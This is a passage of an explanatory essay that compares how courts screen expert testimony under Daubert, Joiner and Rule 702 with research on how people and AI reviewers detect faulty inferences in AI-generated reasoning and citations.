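In *Anderson*, the trial judge drew the inference and the appellate court had to respect it. Courts are more suspicious of an expert witness's inferences. Before a jury hears the expert, the judge can exclude an opinion that the evidence doesn't support. Judges therefore often deal with experts whose sources are genuine but whose conclusions may not follow from them.

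### Looking at the method

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific testimony only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court dropped this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two families blamed their sons' birth defects on Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. No published study had found that Bendectin caused birth defects in humans. The families' experts concluded that it could, based on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published human data.

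*Daubert* made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must ensure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. A judge might ask whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether it has been through peer review, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. The judge's focus had to be "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". Juries would weigh the conclusions, using cross-examination and opposing evidence.

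An expert can use a respectable method and still claim more than the results allow. A judge who looks only at the method can miss this, though that limit seems to spare judges from deciding scientific disputes. For example, if the method is to read all the studies and weigh them, the judge has little to object to, whatever the expert concludes.

### Four real studies and a cancer claim

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the problem four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. In 1983 the city found that some of the fluid contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. Joiner developed lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, but he claimed that PCBs and related chemicals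 had "promoted" the disease, and his experts agreed.

Some of the evidence Joiner's experts relied on came from infant mice that developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The experts might have had good reasons for applying the mouse results to him, but his side didn't give any. Instead, it argued as if the question were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

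The experts also relied on four studies of people:

| People studied | Deaths from lung cancer | Why the study didn't support the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Former workers at an Italian capacitor plant, exposed to PCBs | Higher than expected | Its authors saw "apparently no grounds" for linking the deaths to exposure at the plant |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois | Somewhat higher than expected | The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the authors didn't suggest a link |
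| Workers at a Norwegian cable company, exposed to mineral oil | Significantly higher | It didn't mention PCBs, and its authors limited their findings to one type of oil |
| A group in Japan exposed to PCBs | Significantly higher | They had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil that they had eaten |

All four studies would pass an existence check. As in the hospital memo, the result of a support check depends on the sentence that cites the study. The Italian study supports the statement that lung cancer deaths were higher than expected, but not the statement that PCBs caused them. The Japanese study is harder to classify because its subjects were exposed to PCBs and did die of lung cancer more often, so a reader who matched the claim to the text might well accept it. The mistake is attributing the deaths to one of several possible causes.

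Joiner's lawyers objected that the trial judge had rejected the experts' conclusions, which judges were supposed to leave alone under *Daubert*. The Supreme Court replied that conclusions and methods "are not entirely distinct from one another". Experts often extrapolate from data, but a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (roughly, "because I say so"). The judge may find that there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion".

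The decision is narrower than this language suggests. The Court was reviewing the trial judge's ruling for abuse of discretion, so it held only that she was entitled to exclude the testimony. As Justice Stevens pointed out, the Court didn't say that a judge who admitted the same testimony would have been wrong.

### Weak studies taken together

Stevens also disagreed with how the trial judge had read the studies. She had taken them one at a time and found each insufficient, but Joiner's experts had never claimed that one study was enough. They had weighed all the evidence together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks and as the companies' own experts had done. Stevens thought an expert could reasonably infer from the Italian study, combined with Monsanto's and others, that PCBs promote lung cancer.

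An invented calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the odds that PCBs promote lung cancer are 1 to 10 before anyone looks at the studies, or about 9%. Suppose also that each study's result is twice as likely if PCBs do promote lung cancer as it is if they don't. Each study then doubles the odds. One study raises them to 2 to 10, a probability of 17%, which is far from enough to win a lawsuit. Four independent studies raise them to

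(1/10) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/10

which is a probability of 62%. A judge who dismissed each study for falling short of 50% would then exclude a conclusion that is more likely than not to be true. But if the Norwegian and Japanese studies reveal nothing about PCBs, because other exposures explain the deaths, only two doublings remain. The odds are then 4 to 10, or 29%, and the judge is right to be sceptical.

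The majority said that the studies were insufficient "whether individually or in combination", but it explained only what was wrong with each one. It also didn't have all the evidence. According to the court of appeals, the experts had relied on work by at least 13 researchers and on several World Health Organization reports. The trial judge had discussed six of the studies, and only one was in the court record. Stevens didn't feel able to judge the experts' reasoning on that basis. A reviewer who checks an AI report's citations one by one could also go wrong, either by approving a conclusion because every citation is accurate or by rejecting it because no single source proves it.

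### The parts of Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now lists what expert testimony must satisfy. It has to help the judge or jury, and it must also meet three requirements that roughly match the checks on an AI's work:

| Requirement | Closest check | The hospital memo |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient facts or data | Source check, plus a judgment about whether the evidence is enough | The trial's figures are accurate, but the memo has no evidence about patients under 65 |
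| Reliable principles and methods | Inference check on the general method | Multiplying a number of patients by a fall in risk is a sound way to estimate avoided admissions |
| Reliable application of the methods to the facts | Inference check on this use of the method | The memo applies the fall in risk to 1,500 patients whom the trial didn't cover |

A source check covers only part of the "sufficient" requirement, because whether evidence is sufficient depends on the conclusion. The trial is sufficient evidence for 20 avoided admissions but not for 80. The rule also distinguishes a bad method from a good method used badly. The memo has the second problem, since its formula is sound but it uses the wrong number of patients.

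Since a 2023 amendment, the rule states that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that many courts had been leaving the requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge was supposed to decide them first. The amendment also changed the last requirement, which had been that the expert reliably applied the method, so that the expert's *opinion* must now reflect a reliable application. This directs the judge's attention to the conclusion the expert gives, including any overstatement added at that stage.

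The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony. An opinion can meet that standard and still be wrong, and the other side can still challenge it before the jury.

### A licence that the expert misread

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied the amended rule in *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025). EcoFactor had won about $20 million from Google over a patent on smart thermostats. Its damages expert had testified that three other companies had agreed to pay EcoFactor a particular per-unit royalty, and he used that rate to calculate what Google owed.

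The three licences were real, but each company had paid a lump sum. The licences mentioned the rate only as the one EcoFactor believed to be reasonable and had used to calculate the sum. At least one also said the payment was not a royalty. Most of the judges concluded that the licences couldn't support the testimony that the companies had agreed to the rate. They ordered a new trial on damages because the expert's opinion wasn't based on sufficient facts or data.

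In *Joiner*, the main dispute was over what the experts could infer from the studies. *EcoFactor* is closer to a failed support check, since the expert attributed to three companies a belief that the licences attributed to EcoFactor. Correct arithmetic afterwards would not have fixed that error. Someone who only checked that the royalty rate appeared in the licences would have found it and might have missed the misattribution.

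Eight of the ten judges joined the majority, and the two dissenters thought it had taken over work that belonged to others. The majority treated the meaning of the licences as a matter of contract interpretation, which is a question of law, so it decided the matter afresh. If the question was what the evidence as a whole showed about the companies' reasons for paying, it was a question of fact, and a jury could have answered it after hearing both sides. As with the insider question in *Lakeridge*, whether the question was classed as law or fact affected how closely the appellate judges reviewed it.

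### Judges who aren't scientists

A judge who rejects a toxicologist's conclusion may know far less about toxicology than the witness does. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried in *Daubert* that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists", although he later wrote the opinion in *Joiner*. Justice Breyer accepted in *Joiner* that judges generally lack the training for this work, and that some of the questions are subtle, especially where the science is uncertain. He also thought mistakes in either direction would do harm, because some chemicals do cause cancer, but lawsuits based on bad science could drive useful ones off the market.

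Part of an expert's skill may also be hard to put into words. One of Joiner's experts, the toxicologist Daniel Teitelbaum, testified that no single study could show whether a chemical had contributed to a patient's cancer. He said he had to combine the studies in his mind with everything he knew about the substance and the exposure, as doctors had done for centuries when making diagnoses. A judge who demands a separate justification for every step might exclude good judgment as well as guesswork.

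The usual reply is that the expert has to explain the science, so the judge doesn't have to work it out alone. Under the notes to an earlier amendment of Rule 702, which Furman quotes, even experts who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. The trial judge in *Joiner* could see that the difference between infant mice and adult humans mattered, and that Joiner's side hadn't addressed it, without knowing whether PCBs affect both in the same way.

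This reply works less well when the expert gives a plausible explanation than when the expert gives none. Suppose a manager with no medical training returns the hospital memo for an explanation, and the new version says why the drug should work equally well at every age. The manager might not be able to tell whether the explanation is any good. Breyer's answer was for judges to get help by questioning experts at hearings before the trial, hiring clerks with scientific training, or appointing independent experts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had told the Court that scientific organisations could recommend suitable people.

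### When nobody can explain the machine's opinion

Rule 702 applies to an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone with no expertise presents an AI's output directly. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

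The federal rules committee drafted a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters objected that "machine-generated" covered too much. Some wanted an expert to vouch for AI evidence in every case, while others thought good test results should be enough.

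The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but didn't advance it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily calls for an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. It would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* suggests that the proposal may never take effect, describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

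The draft's explanatory note is still useful because it covers cases where nobody can explain how an AI reached its result. It says the court should usually find that the side offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But that side could succeed if an expert described how developers trained the system and if validation studies showed a low error rate. The court would ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether the training data represented the relevant population, and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system.

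The draft would therefore allow a record of good results to replace an explanation, much as outcome-based training rewards an AI for its results without any check of its steps. This seems reasonable for a program that performs the same narrow task thousands of times, but it is harder to apply to a model that writes a different memo every day. A 5% error rate on memos about trials whose patients resemble the hospital's would be little help in judging a memo that applies a trial to patients of a different age.

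The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule usually bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and its exceptions would help courts decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee thought the rule was a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI process.

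### A right result for the wrong reasons

Rule 702 governs whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. Once a court or agency has reached a decision, a reviewer can judge either the result or the reasons given for it, and American courts do both.

An appellate court can generally affirm a lower court's result on any ground that the record supports. Suppose a trial judge dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff filed it too late. The appellate court finds that the judge miscounted the days, but that the claim had no legal basis anyway. It can affirm the dismissal because the claim had no legal basis, since sending the case back would only lead the judge to the same result with a better explanation.

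Courts treat government agencies differently under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission was overseeing the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought preferred shares while the Commission was considering the plan. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company on the same terms as other investors. It found no fraud, but believed that earlier court decisions on the duties of company managers required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganisations also justified the order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission hadn't relied on it when making the order.

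The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time explaining it by its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers lost in the end. The first decision, four years earlier, still served a purpose, because Congress had given the choice of policy to the Commission. If the justices had supplied the missing reason themselves, they would have been making that choice in its place. An appellate court can correct a trial judge's legal reasoning without this problem, because it has the authority to decide the law.

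A reviewer of AI work could follow either rule, depending on what they know. A physician who finds the memo's explanation for its figure of 20 muddled can work out why 20 is right and use it. A manager who couldn't supply the missing argument would do better to judge the memo on the reasons it gives and return it if those reasons are inadequate. Returning work takes much less time with an AI than with an agency, since the AI may write a new explanation in a minute. But the AI can also more easily write an explanation that merely fits the old answer.

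### Cassation

The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, takes the facts as the lower courts found them and decides whether those courts applied the law correctly. By its own account, it is not a third level of trial. If it annuls a decision, it usually sends the case to another court to judge again, although since 2016 it has been able to settle some civil cases itself.

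The Court of Cassation can annul a decision because its reasons are missing or contradict one another, or because it lacks a "legal basis", meaning that the lower court's findings don't include everything needed to justify the result. Suppose a court orders a builder to pay for a collapsed wall under a rule that requires fault, but never says what the builder did wrong. The Court can annul the order without deciding whether the builder was at fault, and the next court may order the builder to pay again after making the missing finding. The gap in such a decision resembles the one in *Joiner*, though it lies between facts and a legal rule instead of between data and a scientific opinion.

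*What cassation taught me about evaluating AI*, a 2026 essay by someone who builds AI systems, applies this idea to language models. It argues that most tests of AI work like an ordinary appeal in France, where the court re-examines the facts and can substitute its own decision. Such tests check the outcome, so they can't reject a right answer that the evidence doesn't justify. A check modelled on cassation would test only whether the model's source justified its claim.

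The author wrote a program to do this. It describes a claim's scope, such as which people the claim covers, how far it generalises, and whether it is causal or only correlational. It then tests whether that scope fits within the source's. In the essay's example, a trial found that one dose of a treatment cut the risk of infection by 77% in at-risk patients, and a model summarised this as "the treatment cuts the risk of infection". The program would reject the summary for extending the result to everyone, even if the treatment does work for everyone.

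This kind of check could reject the hospital memo's 80 and still accept 20, which a search for matching numbers could not do. But it would also reject every extrapolation, even a sound one, unless the reviewer supplied the further evidence that justified it. *Joiner* allows experts to extrapolate if they can explain the step, so a failed scope check is better treated as a reason to ask for an explanation than as proof of an error.

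The author was disappointed with the program. They had proved that it judged only the justification for a claim and never the claim's truth, but what they had proved turned out to be obvious, and other researchers had already built similar tools. The author concluded that cassation had provided a clear vocabulary for a distinction that AI researchers describe under a dozen names, but no better way to check a justification.

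The hard part was reading a claim's scope correctly from ordinary text, and the program had to rely on a fallible AI model for this. The hospital memo is an easy case because it states that its 2,000 patients are of all ages. If it had said only "our patients", the model would have had to infer that this included people under 65, and if it had missed this, it would have accepted the figure of 80.

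## Can reviewers find a faulty inference?

A judge can exclude an expert's opinion for an analytical gap only if the judge notices it. The case for judging each step of an AI's reasoning likewise depends on how well reviewers spot bad inferences. If reviewers usually miss these errors, reading the steps takes time and may only make them more confident in a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this ability in members of the public, students, doctors and AI models.

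### Explanations and sources

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and had made half of them wrong. Some answers included an explanation, some included links to three sources, some included both and some included neither.

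| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why a wrong answer on its own persuaded more people than a right one. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten. Even so, people's average accuracy across right and wrong answers never rose much above chance.

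Sources might have helped more if people had opened them more often. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that difference may come from differences between people who click and people who don't. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers, which a source that merely discusses the right topic wouldn't do.

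People doing their own work can also skip easy checks. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI tools for tasks they had already planned. None of those who used Google's Gemini tried its double-check feature. Some tools also made checking awkward by listing sources that their text never referred to, so readers had to guess what those sources were for.

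Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. A reader could spot this mistake without opening a source or knowing any geography. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent (70%) than when it was consistent (83%), though the comparison is rough because the two groups involved different questions. Even so, 70% is a high rate of overreliance when the evidence against the answer is in the same paragraph.

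### Research that confirmed the wrong answer

Kim's participants spent only a minute or so on each question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much longer. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI, and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

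GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it, no better than if they had accepted every answer. I estimate that they spent about 1,700 hours in total, assuming 20 minutes for each of 48 questions.

The non-experts' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when the answers were right. Many of them treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote of a wrong answer that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is a natural mistake for someone new to a subject, who may not recognise contrary evidence or know where to look for it. GPT-4's guidance did little to help. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested for its wrong answers were likely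 to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These people followed the model less, and did better than the others when it was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, so they may have made people trust the model less without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

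A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging. In that study, people who could talk to a language model answered exam questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people were more often right after short ones. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the others. Their combined accuracy is

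0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

This is higher than the model's 75% on those questions, even though the person found no flaw in its reasoning. The advantage shrinks as models learn what people used to know better.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

Counting how often readers reach the right verdict can make a justification look more useful than it is. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time too. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a *balanced verifiability score* to deal with this. It sorts a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly before seeing the justification. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 90 of them right:

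| The answer | Verdict without the justification | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Wrong | Reject | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Right | Reject | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Right | Accept | 80 | 78 (97.5%) |

In the first group, a useful justification exposes an error that the reader had missed. In the second, it at least doesn't talk the reader out of a correct suspicion. In the third it wins the reader over to a right answer, and in the last it leaves a correct verdict alone. The score is the plain average of the four percentages:

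(0.33 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.975) / 4 ≈ 0.71

The reader in this example correctly judges 91 of the 100 answers, but the score is only 0.71 because the justifications expose few of the errors. A reader who accepted everything would score 0.5, the same as someone who guessed.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one. That is a difference of four judgments, with 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that justifications do harm. The results also give no sign that justifications help, at least for students who can work out most of the problems themselves. Justifications raised the accuracy of three small AI models from 55% to 85% when the models had to answer immediately.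 The models also reached 85% without justifications when they could reason first.

The researchers then used these AI models in place of human readers to compare seven other models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and those errors are difficult to spot. The score partly allows for this by separating answers that a reader can judge unaided from those that a reader can't.

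Training may also contribute. Zhu and colleagues tested a small open model, Tulu, at different stages of its development. On school mathematics problems, its score in the first group fell from 0.72 to 0.60 after training on people's preferences between answers. They suggest that this training makes every answer sound more fluent, which removes some of the clues that an answer is wrong.

Rewording the justifications didn't raise the scores, and neither did stating how confident the model was. Two methods that added information from outside the original answer did raise them. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, it rewrote the justification using the results of an outside fact-check. This fits the argument for source checks, that a reviewer needs something to compare the AI's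 text with.

### Making the steps easier to follow

Readers may miss errors partly because AI models present their reasoning as a block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) presented solutions to school mathematics problems in four formats. The first was ordinary text. The second divided the text into steps that the reader could click through, with a different colour for each quantity. The third resembled a computer program, with a panel that tracked the value of each variable. The fourth was a diagram in which lines connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

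The researchers showed 125 undergraduates ten solutions each, all in the same format, and asked them to find any mistakes:

| Format | Correctly judged the solution right or wrong | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students also took slightly less time with the three interactive formats, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

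Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained a planted mistake. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average for any format. The first column is therefore weak evidence of how students would do with mostly sound work, where false alarms matter more. The second column is better evidence, because a student can't locate a faulty step just by being suspicious. In that column, the diagram raised scores by 19 percentage points, which is a lot for a change in layout.

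These problems had four to seven steps and needed only school mathematics, so the students knew enough to recognise a mistake. A diagram of the hospital memo would show that the figure of 80 comes from 2,000 patients and a fall of four percentage points. A reader might then ask where each number came from and notice the difference in age. But the diagram wouldn't show whether the drug works as well in younger patients.

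### Doctors who check an AI's advice

Most people in these experiments had no expertise in what they were checking. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from the guidelines or textbooks it cited. They had to say whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own.

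The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

To measure overreliance separately from this improvement, the researchers looked at the 48 decisions in which a physician had begun with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The result depended heavily on what the physician thought of the citations:

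- When they thought that none of the passages supported the AI's answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases.
- When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23.

The same judgment helped them when the AI was right. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

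These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive. A physician who was already wavering might have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. Still, if the AI's answer was wrong, no passage can have established it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence to settle the question. The physicians therefore had to check the inference as well as the support, by deciding whether a general passage justified an answer about a particular patient. Kim's participants benefited from sources that often stated the correct fact outright, which is much easier to check.

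Written reasoning seems to have helped doctors more than it helped Kim's participants. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4 output that gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

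The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures give this only limited support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75%. The benefit of showing the reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but not when they kept only the cases in which it was equally right or wrong in all three forms. That comparison left out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference.

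Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses. When its first suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages doctors from thinking of others.

Errors in the reasoning hardly mattered. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% of the time if it wasn't. This may have been sensible, because they could see the scans and only had to name the disease. But it means radiologists can use an AI's advice well without noticing, or perhaps without caring, that its explanation is wrong.

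Expertise reduces overreliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time and inexperienced ones 79.7%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%. The suggestions came with no reasoning to check, so the radiologists were giving up their own reading of the image because it differed from the AI's.

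### AI reviewers and physics problems

An AI reviewer may have subject knowledge that most people lack, and it can read every step of a long document. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models find errors in each other's reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The mistakes in the 237 solutions were the models' own, not planted by the researchers. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements.

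Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the right answer but had an error in the reasoning. A check of the final answer alone would pass all 24, so they are the best test of whether a reviewer can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

Eight AI models then reviewed the solutions, first without knowing the right answer. Each model's score was the average of two rates, the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The eight models averaged 64%. The strongest, Fable 5, scored 84%, flagging 73% of the flawed solutions and passing 96% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so it scored barely better than chance.

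When the researchers gave the models the right answer, the average score rose to 80%. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, of which the models flagged 30 percentage points more. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error, the share flagged fell by eight points, even though the prompt warned that a right answer could rest on bad reasoning. With so few solutions, that fall could be chance, but there is no evidence of a gain.

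A program that compared the final answers and ignored the reasoning would have done better than most of these reviewers. It would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the 24, and raise no false alarms:

(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 ≈ 0.89

An AI model can therefore score 80% and look like a good judge of reasoning when much of its success comes from checking the answer. The models also struggled to locate errors, naming the exact first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions without the answer and in 38% with it.

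Yeadon and colleagues also showed the models one step at a time, as a supervisor might to stop an AI before it acts on a mistake. The average score dropped slightly, to 61%. One likely reason is that false alarms add up. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes without a false alarm only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

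### When the reviewer is told the wrong answer

The solutions with wrong answers might contain more obvious errors than the other 24. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer they gave the reviewers. They tested seven of the eight models this way.

In one version, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the reviewing models that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. Fable 5, which had been the best reviewer, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

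The models even accepted solutions in which they had already found an error. Without being given an answer, they had identified the exact first false step in 177 cases. When they reviewed the same solutions with the true answer, they accepted only two of these, but they accepted 98 when the supplied answer matched the solution's mistake.

In the other version, the researchers took 50 solutions they considered sound and told the reviewing models that a different, wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than on the conclusion.

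Confirmation from a reliable authority is a good reason to trust an argument more, but the authority may be mistaken. The researchers found faulty official answers to 16 of the 99 physics questions they had examined closely. Reviewers of expert work often hear what other people believe. If a hospital told an AI reviewer that a consultant had already confirmed the figure of 80 avoided admissions, the reviewer might pass a memo that it would otherwise have sent back. A hospital that wants an independent opinion of the reasoning would do better to leave that information out.

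### How much the errors matter

The 24 errors behind right answers also provide some evidence for judging an AI by its results. The researchers sorted them by how they affected the conclusion:

| The error | Solutions | Found without the right answer | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an approach that the model abandoned, or a mistake that it repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a side remark that the answer didn't depend on | 7 | 45% | 38% |
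| In a calculation, but too small or too limited to change the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 | 88% | 56% |

Only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer. One was in the response to a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge makes a certain resonance frequency go up or down. The model's argument was about an amplitude instead. Its answer, "down", happened to be right because the mute's extra weight lowers the frequency.

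Of the 154 solutions with right answers, only two, or about 1.3%, rested on a bad argument. Two is too few to show how well reviewers find serious errors, but someone with a trustworthy answer key could have accepted all 154 and rarely accepted a bad argument. Much of what a step-by-step review would have caught didn't affect the answer. Checking against a key is less reliable where a right answer is easier to reach by luck, as in a diagnosis with two or three possibilities, and a reviewer without a key can't do it.

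Reviewers who check the steps may not agree on where the first mistake is. In a trial run, six trained annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In the main study, the human and AI annotations agreed on whether there was an error for 79% of the solutions that both covered. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same one about half the time. Often two neighbouring steps were both defensible. A developer who rewards or penalises individual steps relies on such labels. People would probably agree more about school mathematics, though, than about some of the hardest physics questions available.

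### AI reviewers of medical and scientific work

Results from other fields suggest that showing an AI reviewer more reasoning may not be the best way to help it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with patients' files and asked six open models to find them. When the models saw only an agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve their performance overall, and it lowered their detection rate for misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points.

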